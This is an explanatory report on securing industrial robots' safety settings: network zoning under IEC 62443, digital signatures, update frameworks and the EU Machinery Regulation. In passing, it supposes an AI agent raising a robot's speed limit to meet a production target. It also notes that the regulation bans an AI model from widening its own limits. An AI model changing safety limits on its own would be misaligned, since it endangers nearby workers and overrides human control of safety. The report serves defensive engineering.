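For some time, Universal Robots responded to security flaws mainly with advice. In July 2018 the US government published an advisory on two flaws in the company's controllers. One could let an attacker reset passwords, and the other let anyone with network access run programs on the robot. According to CISA, IOActive had disclosed one of them first. AusCERT's *Universal Robots announce critical vulnerabilities in their controllers* (2018) reproduces the advisory. The company's recommendations, which did not include a patch, were to let only trusted people near the controls, to leave the robot off the network unless the job required it, and never to connect it directly to the internet.

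Alias Robotics said in 2020 that it had waited more than 100 days for a fix to flaws it had reported. In protest, it worked with other contributors to publish flaws in Universal Robots' arms for a week, bringing the public total to 86. Such totals are a poor measure of the danger to safety settings. Chan and colleagues counted 92 entries for the UR3 in a public database of robot flaws. Of these, 81 concerned outdated Linux components and only 11 were in the robot's own software.

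Version 5.10 of the software for Universal Robots' newer arms brought larger changes. It added a configurable firewall and better support for encrypted connections, according to the manufacturer's statement in NIST's *CVE-2018-10635 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. Owners can also set their own administrator password, switch off individual network services and stop the robot from running scripts off a USB stick, according to the company's release notes. Universal Robots' *Cybersecurity Threat Assessment*, which covers a still newer generation of software, describes robots that ship with network services disabled and a separate password for the safety settings.

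Newer software has also had faults. Universal Robots' *SAFETY NOTICE* (2026) warned that some network services kept running while the screen showed them as disabled, although the firewall worked correctly. In May 2026 the company disclosed a flaw, fixed in version 5.25.1, that let someone on the network take control of the main computer's operating system without a password. Neither notice shows that an outsider can change a safety parameter on these arms, but taking over the main computer was an early step in IOActive's demonstration.

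The arms studied by IOActive and by Chan and colleagues belong to an older generation, but robots can stay in service for many years. Universal Robots states in NIST's *CVE-2018-10633 Detail* that security for those models "relies on boundary protection (firewalls) and trusted clients on the network". The safety settings of an older arm therefore depend on the security of the factory network.

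## From 2020: separate network zones for safety equipment

The main standard for protecting factory networks is IEC 62443, a series of documents on the security of industrial control systems. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation (ISA) develop it together, and a draft European standard for machinery draws on it. Under IEC 62443, a factory sorts its equipment into groups and controls what passes between them, so that someone who breaks into an office computer cannot move directly to a robot.

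A *zone* is a group of equipment with common security needs, and a *conduit* is a controlled connection between zones. According to *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from the industry alliance ISAGCA, a factory may group equipment by how critical it is, what it does, where it stands, who needs access or who is responsible for it. Robots in three different halls can therefore share a zone, while a robot belongs in a different zone from the office computer next to it.

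Part 3-2 of the series, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), describes how to draw the zones. The factory first lists its equipment and estimates the worst harm a break-in could cause. It then divides the equipment into zones, studies the risks in more detail if the first estimate was too high to accept, and writes down the security requirements for the owner to approve. Organizations tolerate different amounts of risk, so two factories with identical robots may have different zones.

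### Four security levels

The factory also chooses a target security level for each zone and conduit. The level describes the kind of attack that the protection should withstand:

| Level | Attack | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental | – | – | – |
| 2 | Deliberate, by simple means | Low | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
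| 4 | Deliberate, by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

The older passwords and checksums roughly fit level 1, since their designers were thinking of mistakes and casual tampering. The researcher who combined six flaws to replace the safety configuration of a Universal Robots arm was probably closer to level 3.

ISAGCA distinguishes between the target level, the level a product can provide and the level the finished installation achieves. A factory might set a target of level 3 for its safety equipment, buy a robot capable of level 2 and try to make up the difference with a firewall. It would have to measure the level achieved after installation to know whether the firewall was enough.

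These levels are separate from functional safety ratings such as performance level d, which reflect how often parts fail, a rate engineers can calculate. PLCnext's *Security levels*, a help page for an industrial control platform, describes the security level as qualitative by comparison. Nobody can calculate a similar rate for intruders, because they choose when to attack and can use the same flaw on every robot of a model.

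### The rule for safety equipment

Under requirement ZCR 3.3 of Part 3-2, a factory must put safety-related equipment in zones that are logically or physically separated from other equipment. If separation is impossible, the factory must treat the whole zone as safety-related. *Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (Klarer and Schlehuber, 2022), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, applies the same rule to railway equipment.

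Safety zones normally need stronger protection than other zones because a break-in could injure someone. An ordinary computer in a safety zone has to meet the same stricter requirements, which gives the owner a good reason to move it elsewhere. If the computer has to stay, the stricter requirements still apply, but they do not put a barrier between it and the safety equipment.

Part 3-2 also recommends separate zones for three kinds of equipment that make a boundary hard to guard:

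- **Wireless devices**, because walls and locked doors don't contain radio signals. The access point, where the wireless and wired networks meet, can then serve as the conduit, with a firewall if necessary.
- **Temporarily connected devices**, such as maintenance laptops and USB drives, because they may also connect to other networks. A handheld device that people use only within one zone can be an exception.
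- **Devices that connect from outside**, such as a supplier's computer for remote maintenance.

### Zones for a factory with 20 robots

Suppose a factory has 20 robot arms, each with a safety controller and a main computer that runs an AI model. An on-site fleet server collects data from the arms and sends them software. Another company trains the models and supplies them through a cloud service. Office staff want production figures, and technicians bring laptops to adjust the robots.

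The safety controllers go into a safety zone together with the laser scanners that detect people, so that a stop signal doesn't have to cross a firewall. The 20 main computers form a control zone. The fleet server goes into a buffer zone between the factory floor and everything else, which is where NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners, would put update servers. The offices, the laptops and the cloud service each get a zone too. The conduits could then have these rules:

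| From | To | May carry | Must not carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controllers | Main computers | Status, stops, checksums | Anything else |
| Main computers | Safety controllers | Commanded and measured motor positions | Safety parameters |
| Main computers | Fleet server | Status, logs, checksums | Commands to other robots |
| Fleet server | Main computers | Programs, AI models, software updates | Safety configurations |
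| Fleet server | Cloud service | Selected performance data | Login details |
| Cloud service | Fleet server | AI models, software updates | Direct connections to robots |
| Fleet server | Offices | Production figures | Robot controls |
| Laptops | Safety controllers | Safety configurations, with a technician at the robot | Remote sessions |

The zones reduce the number of possible connections between machines. If the 20 main computers and the fleet server share one open network, any machine can contact any other, which makes 21 × 20 / 2 = 210 possible connections. If each main computer can contact only the fleet server, 20 remain. An intruder on one robot then can't go directly to another, but the fleet server is still connected to all of them.

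In a "status out, no settings in" arrangement, the factory sends status to the cloud service but accepts nothing in return. An intruder who takes full control of the service may learn a lot about the robots but has no way to send the arms a new speed limit.

The factory in the table also allows software updates through the conduit to the robot's main computer. Its rules would block a safety configuration sent by the fleet server, but not a false software update. Once the false update is running, the only boundary left is the one between the main computer and the safety controller. If the safety controller accepts new parameters from the main computer, the update can supply them from inside the robot without any forbidden setting crossing the factory network.

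A software package may also contain new software for the safety controller itself, as some ABB upgrades do. A filter that looks for changed limits would not help much in that case, because the package changes the program that enforces those limits. NCSC lists software updates, infected laptops and poor working habits among the ways malicious code can get into a trusted network.

### What each kind of separation stops

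With *logical separation*, devices share cables and switches, but rules determine which of them may communicate. At a minimum, NCSC wants access lists between zones. These lists permit or refuse traffic by address, port and protocol. They can block an office computer from reaching a safety controller, but on a permitted connection they cannot distinguish a request to read the speed limit from a command to change it.

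A firewall with deep packet inspection examines the contents of each message, so it can let read commands through and block write commands, which is roughly what "no settings in" requires. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, and anyone who takes over the firewall may then be able to read or alter the messages.

Inspection works best on simple data. NCSC recommends comparing each message with a description of a valid one, including the values it may contain. This is easy for a speed limit, which is one number in a known range. For an AI model made up of millions of numbers, a firewall can check the file's format and size, but these are almost no guide to how the robot will move.

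The rules should also cover unexpected traffic and failure of the firewall. The IEC 62443 requirements for network devices, which appear in WinCC OA's *IEC 62443 FR*, include refusing all traffic except listed exceptions and closing the connection when the boundary device fails. ISAGCA adds that safety functions must continue to work when this happens. An onboard safety controller helps here because it can stop the robot's arm without an outside network.

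*Physical separation* means that the zones share no cable, switch or radio link. It stops every network attack from outside, including those that a badly configured firewall would let through. But it does not stop attacks from a laptop or USB stick carried into the zone, and researchers used a USB stick to install a false update on a UR3. It also stops useful information from leaving the zone, so someone who wants to compare the checksums of 20 robots has to walk to each of them.

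A *one-way link*, or data diode, is hardware that can pass data in only one direction. If it points out of the safety zone, it lets status data out and blocks incoming commands, even if someone misconfigures the network. NCSC notes that a site can keep such a link running when it cuts its other connections during an attack, so staff can still see what is happening.

A diode controls only the direction of data flow, so one that points inwards delivers a false update as reliably as a real one. A pair of diodes, one for each direction, does not solve the problem if ordinary software on the trusted side has to process whatever arrives. NCSC specifically advises against this arrangement.

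A ban on inbound connections still allows data to come in, though it is easily confused with a one-way link. NCSC wants equipment inside the factory to open every connection, so that no port is open to connections from outside. Once a connection is open, data can travel in both directions. A robot that contacts the fleet server every night to ask for new software complies with the ban and still receives whatever the server sends.

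### The boundary inside the robot

In the 20-robot factory, the limits ultimately depend on the conduit between each main computer and its safety controller. The factory cannot put a firewall there because the conduit is inside the robot.

It cannot use an outward-only data diode there either, at least on a robot designed like ABB's, because the safety controller gets its motor positions through the main computer and the link must carry data in. The safety controller itself must therefore reject new parameters sent over that link or require approval from another source.

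Two boards in one case may have only a narrow link between them, so a shared case is not necessarily a problem. The separation is harder to judge if one unit performs both functions, as on ABB's newer hardware. A shared network is worse. On the MiR100, researchers reached the safety PLC directly from the robot's wireless network.

The main computer and the safety controller also often share a maintenance tool, such as the pendant of a Universal Robots arm or a PC connected to an ABB robot. NCSC says people should trust the device they use for administration at least as much as the system they administer. By that standard, a laptop that can change safety parameters needs at least as much protection as the safety controller.

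If an owner cannot separate the two computers, ZCR 3.3 makes the whole robot a safety zone, including the AI model and the network services. The fleet server's software then goes straight into a safety zone. For the boundaries of such zones, Klarer and Schlehuber recommend read-only devices such as data diodes, or a specially configured and certified firewall. A diode would end remote updates, while a firewall could still allow them, but only with some other evidence that an update was harmless.

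Giving each robot its own boundary also costs money. Klarer and Schlehuber rate a professional security device for a single machine as very expensive, an industrial one as expensive, and protection built into the machine as cheap to buy and run. Robot manufacturers are therefore in the best position to build in this boundary, and they only have to design it once.

### Relying on the customer's network

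Universal Robots leaves much of the work to its customers. Its *Cybersecurity Requirements* tells them to connect a robot only to a trusted, properly secured network that has only trusted devices on it. They must block inbound connections to the robot from adjacent networks and restrict its outgoing connections to the smallest relevant set of ports, protocols and addresses. They must also control physical access to the robot and check that add-on software is authentic and unaltered.

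This division of labour is reasonable in some respects, because the manufacturer doesn't know which machines a factory needs to connect. However, the robot's protection then depends on work that the manufacturer cannot check, and few respondents in the 2017 survey reported an audit of their robot network.

The newer arms have their own firewall. Universal Robots' *Secure setup of UR cobots* explains how to accept connections from only one group of computers or a single computer, and how to close individual ports. An enabled network service overrides a closed port, so the owner also has to switch off unused services. These settings help keep strangers out of the main computer, but they don't separate it from the safety controller.

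For equipment that no longer receives security updates, NCSC accepts network separation only as a temporary measure and wants a date for replacement. It also says that such equipment should not perform any security function. This is awkward for a factory with an old robot arm that could mechanically last another ten years.

### What governments advise for AI

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, but much of its advice also makes sense for factories.

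The agencies write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because the models are unreliable and tend to invent plausible but false information. They also warn that someone could manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to get around safety measures. They hold humans responsible for functional safety.

A robot can follow this advice and still use an AI model to choose its movements, as long as a separate safety controller controls when it stops. But if an AI agent had permission to change the safety parameters and raised a speed limit to meet a production target, it would be making a safety decision.

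CISA and its partners prefer that the site send out the data an AI system needs, directly or through an intermediary, without giving the system permanent inbound access. New connections should go through the site's existing buffer zone. Operators should also ask suppliers whether a product can work without a constant cloud connection, and keep control over when its AI features are on.

This advice fits an AI system that analyzes exported data and predicts when a pump will fail. The guidance places large language models mainly in business networks. The advice is harder to apply to a robot that runs its own model, because each new version of the model has to reach the robot from outside. The agencies recommend testing AI systems away from production equipment before using them, but they set no rule for who may change a robot's safety parameters or how.

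### Robots that cross the boundaries

Cloud-managed robots are designed to communicate across zone boundaries. The supplier wants to collect data from every robot, use it to improve the model and send the update back, and a customer who blocks that traffic loses part of what they paid for. A mobile robot adds a radio link and may travel through several zones. Critics can fairly say that a zone diagram with a fixed boundary around each work cell does not describe such a machine.

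Engineers who favour zones can reply that the boundary may travel with the robot. The safety controller and its sensors form a small zone on board, and the main computer belongs to another. The main computer can then receive updates by radio, while new safety parameters have to come by a separate route that requires somebody at the robot. Similarly, NCSC says it may be appropriate to allow administration of critical security controls only through local physical access. It also advises that monitoring and analysis systems should not directly control equipment, so a fleet server that displays speed limits would not need the power to change them.

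Such a design connects zones with very different security needs, and the standard may not give engineers enough guidance on how to connect them. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* argues that conduits in particular need more detailed treatment, and outlines a process for connecting zones with different security levels.

The reply is convincing for a robot whose safety controller rejects parameters from the main computer and whose remote updates don't change the safety controller's software. It doesn't work for a robot that keeps its safety limits in the same software as its AI model, because no internal boundary protects those limits.

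Even on a suitable robot, keeping safety settings out of the fleet channel makes changes slower. If each local visit takes half an hour, changing all 20 arms takes ten hours of a technician's time. A supplier with 10,000 robots at customers' sites would need 5,000 hours, plus travel, and would be tempted to use the fleet channel instead. Urgent corrections that make the limits stricter would be delayed too.

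## Digital signatures on safety settings and software updates

A checksum cannot show who changed a robot's safety configuration, because computing it requires no secret. This is also true of longer checksums, including cryptographic hashes, which are designed so that nobody can practically find two files with the same value. A hash only shows that a file matches a number, so an intruder can replace both if they arrive together.

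A *keyed code*, such as HMAC, adds a secret key to the calculation. The sender and the robot both have the key, and the robot repeats the calculation to check that the results match. This takes little computing power and works well between two devices. In a fleet, however, every robot needs a key to check its files, and anyone who has that key can also create valid codes. If 10,000 robots share one key, someone who extracts it from one scrapped robot can approve settings for all the others. Giving each robot its own key avoids this, but the manufacturer then has to protect 10,000 keys.

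A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key creates the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it but cannot create another. The robot can therefore check a file without holding any secret.

| | Checksum | Keyed code | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is secret? | Nothing | A key that both sides share | The private key |
| Who can create a valid value? | Anyone | Anyone with the shared key | Only the holder of the private key |
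| Who can check it? | Anyone | Anyone with the shared key | Anyone with the public key |

### A signature by hand

RSA, a common signature method, works with remainders. Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a speed limit of 0.6 metres per second, written as 6, the integrator raises 6 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

6⁷ = 279,936 = 8,482 × 33 + 30

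The signature is 30. The robot raises it to the power of 3 and again keeps the remainder:

30³ = 27,000 = 818 × 33 + 6

The result is 6, which matches the limit. If an intruder changes the limit to 14, or 1.4 metres per second, without changing the signature, the robot still gets 6 and rejects the file because 6 does not match 14. Making a correct signature for 14 requires the private key.

In this example the private key is easy to find, because 33 is 3 × 11 and the number 7 follows from those factors. Real RSA keys typically use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody can factor in practice. Real systems also sign a hash of the whole file instead of a single setting.

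### From approval to activation

Suppose an integrator wants to use a signed configuration to raise a robot arm's speed limit from 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second. Two update systems provide most of the necessary checks. The Update Framework, or TUF, protects collections of software that many computers download from. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) explains its design. *Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016) describes the second system, Uptane, which adapts TUF to cars. Neither system was designed for robots, so the sequence below adapts them.

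Before approving a change, the person responsible for safety compares the new limits with the risk assessment. Along with the limits, the signed file has to contain the robot's serial number, a version number and an expiry date, because an intruder could change anything outside it. In this example, the arm is running version 12 and the new file is version 13.

The approver signs the file with a private key, preferably on a device that is never connected to a network. The device should display the limits in ordinary units, because the approver cannot tell from a hash whether the speed limit is 0.6 or 6 metres per second.

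**Delivery.** The signature protects the file's contents on any route, including the fleet server or a USB stick, but it does not guarantee that the file arrives. Somebody who controls the network can keep offering the robot an old file, which Samuel and colleagues call a freeze attack. This matters most when the new configuration contains stricter limits. Expiry dates help the robot detect old files, but only if it has the correct date, and Kuppusamy and colleagues point out that the small computers in cars usually lack reliable clocks. In their design, each computer sends a random number to a time server, which signs the current time together with that number so that an intruder can't reuse an earlier answer. On a robot, the expiry date should govern when the safety controller may accept a file, and limits it has already accepted should stay in force after the file expires.

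The safety controller checks the signature with its stored public key and compares the serial number in the file with its own. It should also check that each value is within the permitted range, because an approver can sign a file that contains a typing error.

In a *rollback attack*, an intruder resends an old settings file whose signature is still valid. For example, version 9 might have allowed the arm to move at 1 metre per second when it still stood behind a fence. To prevent this attack, the safety controller stores its current version number and refuses any file that isn't newer. To restore the old limits, someone has to sign them again under a new version number. This takes more work than restoring a backup, but it prompts a person to consider whether the old limits suit the present layout.

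The safety controller must check the signature before it records the new version number. Otherwise, a forged file with a very high number could block every genuine file after it, much as a false update could block official software on the UR3. The main computer must also be unable to reset the stored number. Uptane has a rule against installing older versions, but *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019), a survey, cites two studies that found Uptane vulnerable to rollback because cars did not check updates properly during installation.

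The safety controller keeps the old configuration until the new one has passed every check, then switches while the robot arm has no power. Someone on site could confirm the change just before the switch. The technician still has to test the new limit on the arm itself, because the approver signed the file before the arm had run with it. A second signature could record that the tests succeeded.

### Why the safety controller should check the signature

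Letting the main computer check the signature and pass the limits on would be cheaper, but an intruder who takes over that computer can skip the check, replace the public key or alter the limits afterwards. A flaw disclosed in May 2026 allowed such a takeover, and Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

Uptane, a system for updating software in cars, has a similar arrangement. One computer downloads the updates and passes them to the others, which control parts such as the engine. A computer with enough capacity performs "full verification", repeating all the checks itself. A weaker one checks only the instructions from an online server called the director. An intruder who takes over the downloading computer and steals the director's key can install any software on the weaker computers. To do the same to a computer with full verification, the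 intruder would also need other keys, including one that approves software for that computer.

Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend full verification for safety-critical computers. If a computer cannot check signatures, they recommend updating it only by physical means, with proof that somebody is present. By the same reasoning, a robot's safety controller that cannot check signatures should not accept remote changes to its limits. Some hardware may be too weak for the full procedure. *CASU* (2022), a design for simple embedded devices, describes the calculations in TUF and Uptane as too heavy for such devices.

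The program that checks the signature also needs protection. *Secure boot* provides this by checking a device's software each time the device starts. *Secure Boot Feature* (Schweizer, 2023) describes how this works on Siemens controllers. The first key is part of the hardware, and the first instructions are in the processor's read-only memory. These instructions check the signature on the next piece of software before running it, that piece checks the one after it, and so on until the applications start. If a check fails, the device restarts.

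Secure boot would prevent a robot from starting with a forged safety program. It does not stop an intruder who exploits a flaw while the genuine program is running. It also may not cover the safety parameters, which differ from site to site and so can't be included in one signed program for every robot. The parameters therefore need their own signature.

With *remote attestation*, a device sends another computer proof of what software it is running. In Uptane, each of the car's computers reports its installed software to the director, with an authentication code made using a secret key it received at the factory. The director compares these reports with the updates it sent. A robot's safety controller could do the same for its safety configuration. The fleet server would send a random number, and the safety controller would sign the number and a hash of the limits in force. An intruder on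 the main computer could block the report but could not forge it or pass off an old one as current.

When checksums are read remotely, the main computer can supply a false number. Attestation would solve this problem, but it only reveals a wrong limit, possibly after the arm has already moved too fast. The server also needs an up-to-date list of approved configurations, or it will report every legitimate change as tampering.

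### Valid signatures on bad files

A signature shows that somebody used a particular private key, but not that the limits in the signed file are safe. If the approver means to allow 0.2 metres per second but signs a file that allows 2 metres per second, the safety controller will accept the signature and apply the wrong limit.

An intruder may not need to steal the key. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to having the key, because the receiving computer can't distinguish the two. They cite a 2008 attack on Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system. The attacker broke into a signing system and signed malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed the key was safe because it was stored in special hardware that required physical access. But the malicious files already had valid signatures, and Red Hat had no secure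 way to make its customers' computers reject them.

Around the same time, an attacker broke into the signing server of Fedora, a related Linux project. Fedora replaced its signing key as a precaution but had to distribute the new key in a package signed with the old one. If the attacker had obtained the old key, they could have distributed a replacement key the same way.

A robot manufacturer that signs everything with a single key would face the same problem. An attacker who stole the key, or had access to the signing server for an afternoon, could sign a file that every robot trusting that key would accept.

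### Several keys with limited powers

TUF is meant to limit the damage after somebody steals a key. It divides the work of approving updates into four roles, each with its own keys:

| Role | What its signature confirms |
|---|---|
| Root | Which keys belong to each role |
| Targets | Which files are genuine |
| Release | Which lists of files belong together |
| Timestamp | Which release is the newest |

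The timestamp key has to sign new files frequently, so it normally stays on a connected server, where it is relatively easy to steal. A thief who has only this key can delay updates but cannot install anything. To install a malicious file, the thief needs control of the timestamp, release and targets roles, or of the root role, whose holders can replace all the other keys. The root keys should therefore be kept offline and rarely used. If a thief gets only a targets key, the root holders can sign a new list of keys that leaves it out.

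TUF can also require several signatures for one role. Under a 2-of-3 rule, three people each have a key and any two must sign. Suppose each key has a 1% chance of theft in a year and the thefts are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least two is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If each signing key has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being stolen, requiring signatures from any two of three keys reduces the chance that a thief can sign an update to about 1 in 3,400. Requiring both of two keys would reduce it further, to 1 in 10,000, but losing either key would then block all updates. With the 2-of-3 rule, the organization can lose one key and still sign updates.

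The percentages are illustrative, and Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can measure the risk to a key precisely. Keeping the keys independent is also hard. Three keys on one server are hardly better than one, and a second signer who approves everything without reading it adds little protection.

The targets role can delegate authority over particular files to someone else. Samuel and colleagues tested this with PyPI, a public collection of more than 8,000 libraries for the Python programming language. In their prototype, each library had its own role, so developers could approve new versions of only their own libraries. A robot manufacturer could separate authority over AI models from authority over safety configurations in the same way.

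### Instructions for one device

Two cars of the same model may need different software, so Uptane's director writes separate instructions for each vehicle. The car sends its identification number, and the director looks up which computers it contains. The director then signs a list that links each computer's serial number to the name and hash of the file that computer should install, so an intruder cannot copy the instructions to another car.

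The director's key must be online because the director signs new instructions whenever a car asks for them. Uptane compensates by having computers with full verification also check that the targets role has approved the file. An attacker who steals only the director's key therefore can't install malicious software on those computers, but can still combine genuine files that don't work together, which could make the car fail.

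The equivalent mistake on a robot could be more dangerous. Thousands of cars can safely run the same engine software, but a configuration for an arm behind a fence may be unsafe for an identical arm beside a workbench. If the director's instructions were the only thing linking configurations to robots, someone with the director's key could send the fenced arm's genuine configuration to the unfenced one. The approvers should therefore include each robot's serial number in the configuration they sign offline.

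Uptane's *Securing Software Updates for Automobiles* reports that several US and international manufacturers have adopted the system, so separate keys and device-specific instructions are practical for large fleets. Uptane's designers did not try to protect against physical tampering, break-ins at the company that builds the software, or flaws in the programs running on the car.

### A stolen key for AI models

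Consider again the factory with 20 robot arms, which gets its AI models from an outside company. Its keys could have these powers:

| What the key approves | Who has it | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | The AI company | 1, online |
| Software for the main computer | The robot manufacturer | 2 of 3, offline |
| Software for the safety controller | The manufacturer's safety team | 2 of 3, offline |
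| Safety configurations | The integrator and two safety managers at the site | 2 of 3, offline |

A thief breaks into the AI company, steals the model key and takes over the company's update server. The thief first sends all 20 arms a false model. The main computers accept it because its signature is valid, and the arms may now drop parts or swing towards people. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research on AI-controlled robots, warns that a tampered model can lead to unsafe physical behaviour. The safety controllers still stop any arm that exceeds 0.6 metres per second.

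The thief next writes a configuration that allows 2 metres per second and signs it with the stolen key. The safety controllers reject it because they accept configurations only with two signatures from the integrator and the safety managers. Even if the thief hides the configuration inside a model file, and the false model takes over the main computer and forwards the new limits, the safety controllers make the same check and reject them. Finally, the thief finds an old configuration with genuine signatures and a higher speed limit. The safety controllers reject this too, because its version number is too low.

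To recover, the holders of the root keys sign a new list that omits the stolen key. This stops the robots from accepting more files from the thief, but somebody still has to remove the false model.

Using separate keys for AI models and safety configurations would not protect a robot if the AI company kept both on its server. It would also fail if the model key could approve software for the safety controller, since someone who stole that key could install a version that doesn't check signatures. Whoever controls the root keys can assign new keys to every role, so sharing a root among all of a manufacturer's robots puts all of them at risk. A factory could reduce that risk by having its own root for safety configurations.

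The robots also need a rule about which supplier may provide which files. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that TUF assumes a single trusted source and has no mechanism for dividing authority between several. In this factory, the models come from the AI company and the safety configurations from the integrator, so the robot manufacturer would have to build that rule into the safety controller.

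### What manufacturers sign now

Public documents show that manufacturers sign software, but there is little evidence that they sign safety configurations. Rockwell Automation, a maker of industrial controllers, adopted a policy of signing most of its devices' built-in software after a US government laboratory raised concerns about the update process. *Firmware Integrity and Trust*, from the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen, states that the company digitally signs the built-in software of its controllers. For the safety parameters of one of its drives, however, Kollmorgen's *Validation* tells the user to check a CRC and perhaps sign a document.

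The word "signature" can be misleading here. In Rockwell Automation's *Safety I/O Configuration Signature*, it means an identification number and the date and time the configuration was last applied. If this signature changes unexpectedly, the connection fails and the module goes into a safe state. This helps against mix-ups, but the description mentions no private key. Yaskawa, a robot manufacturer, puts a CRC and a time stamp on its safety files and says they can help detect manipulation. Like other checksums, a CRC is more useful against careless changes than against intruders.

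The large robot manufacturers describe other protections. FANUC (2024) lists secure file transfers, firewalls and user passwords for a new controller. Universal Robots gives its newer robots a digital certificate that identifies the robot but not the person who approved its limits. ABB's safety manual describes checksums and user permissions. KUKA (2026) announced that it was the first robot manufacturer to have a system certified to security level 2 of IEC 62443-4-2, the part of the standard that covers individual components. The announcement mentions controlled access and secure communication but not signed safety configurations. Some of these companies may sign safety configurations without advertising it.

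The closest public example is a programmable controller, not a robot. According to PLCnext Technology's *Integrity check for automation projects*, its controllers can check digital signatures on ordinary and safety-related projects from software version 2025.0 onward. A project contains the programs and settings an engineer loads onto the controller. The site can also require a signed time stamp from a separate server.

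By default, the controller compares only a hash, and if the comparison fails, it displays a warning and runs the project anyway. An administrator has to turn on signature checking and set the controller to reject files that fail. Even then, the engineer's software signs the project automatically when the engineer sends it to the controller. The signature shows that somebody had the signing key and its password, but it doesn't show that a second person checked the safety settings.

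## 2023 to 2026: law and standards on changing safety settings

Robot manufacturers have so far largely decided for themselves how well to protect safety settings against deliberate changes. The EU will require this protection from 20 January 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) starts to apply. The law, known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and sets the safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine.

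The regulation covers more kinds of robot than ISO's standard for industrial robots, because it protects consumers as well as workers. It also applies to partly completed machinery, such as a robot arm without a tool, to the extent that its requirements are relevant. It exempts military machines, machines built for temporary research use in laboratories, and many household appliances. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably exempt, but a humanoid that does housework is harder to classify.

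### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Section 1.1.9 of the regulation's Annex III covers protection against corruption, meaning accidental or illegitimate changes to a machine's software or data. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that are critical for safety, which clearly include safety parameters, and protect them adequately against such changes. Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, even if the device is remote, so the rule covers a fleet server as well as a technician's laptop. The machine must also collect evidence whenever somebody modifies its software or configuration, with or without permission.

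Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", which goes well beyond the typing errors and damaged files that older rules on safety settings addressed. By 2027, ten years after IOActive replaced the safety configuration of a Universal Robots arm, a manufacturer could hardly call a similar attack unforeseeable.

Neither section specifies a technique, so a manufacturer has to decide whether "adequate" protection means a password, a checksum or a digital signature, and defend that choice if an authority asks.

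Extra rules apply to machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, which roughly means machines that learn. Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Article 3, which contains the regulation's main definitions, does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a robot whose AI model changes only when the manufacturer sends a new version.

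### Who may not widen a limit

Point (d) of section 1.2.1 requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may change the settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. This would ban an AI model from raising its own robot's speed limit to finish a job sooner if the higher speed endangered anyone.

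The European Union defines "operator" much more broadly than the definition in ISO's robot standard, which covers only the person who performs tasks with the robot. The EU definition includes anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so a technician who edits the safety configuration is an operator.

Technicians may still make safe changes, such as raising an arm's speed limit from 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second when the arm is behind a fence. But the machine's design has to prevent the same change where it would endanger someone, and a safety controller cannot detect whether an arm is fenced. In practice, manufacturers can restrict the range of permitted values and control who may change them, as many already do.

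Point (d) does not mention changes by the manufacturer, such as raising a speed limit on all its robots through its fleet channel. The better reading is that the manufacturer may make such changes, because point (d) makes it responsible for establishing the limits, and a manufacturer that revises its risk assessment can presumably revise the limits as well. One could argue instead that the engineer who sends the new limit is "adjusting" the machines and is therefore an operator, since the definition does not require anyone to be near the robot.

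The regulation would still restrict which limits the manufacturer could send. Section 1.2.1 also forbids uncontrolled changes to a machine's parameters that could lead to a hazardous situation, whoever causes them. Section 1.1.9 applies to the manufacturer's own server as well as to outsiders' computers. A robot that let one faulty update remove the speed limit beside a workbench would arguably violate both sections. But the regulation does not specifically require local confirmation or a new validation before a manufacturer's new limit takes effect.

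The legal manufacturer may also be someone other than the company that built the arm. Universal Robots classifies its arms as partly completed machinery. An integrator who combines such an arm with a gripper, a fence and a conveyor, and sells the result, is the manufacturer of the finished machine, as is a factory that does this for its own use. The limits in point (d) then come from the integrator's or the factory's risk assessment, and the arm's supplier would have a weaker claim to change them remotely.

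Official guidance has not yet settled these questions. The European Commission is writing a guide to the regulation, and its machinery expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an article from a compliance software maker, one of these chapters covers section 1.1.9 and points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1. Point (d) is not on that list. The guide will not be legally binding.

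### When an update counts as a new machine

The regulation has a separate rule for major changes after a sale. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a physical or digital change that meets three conditions:

- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It makes further protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

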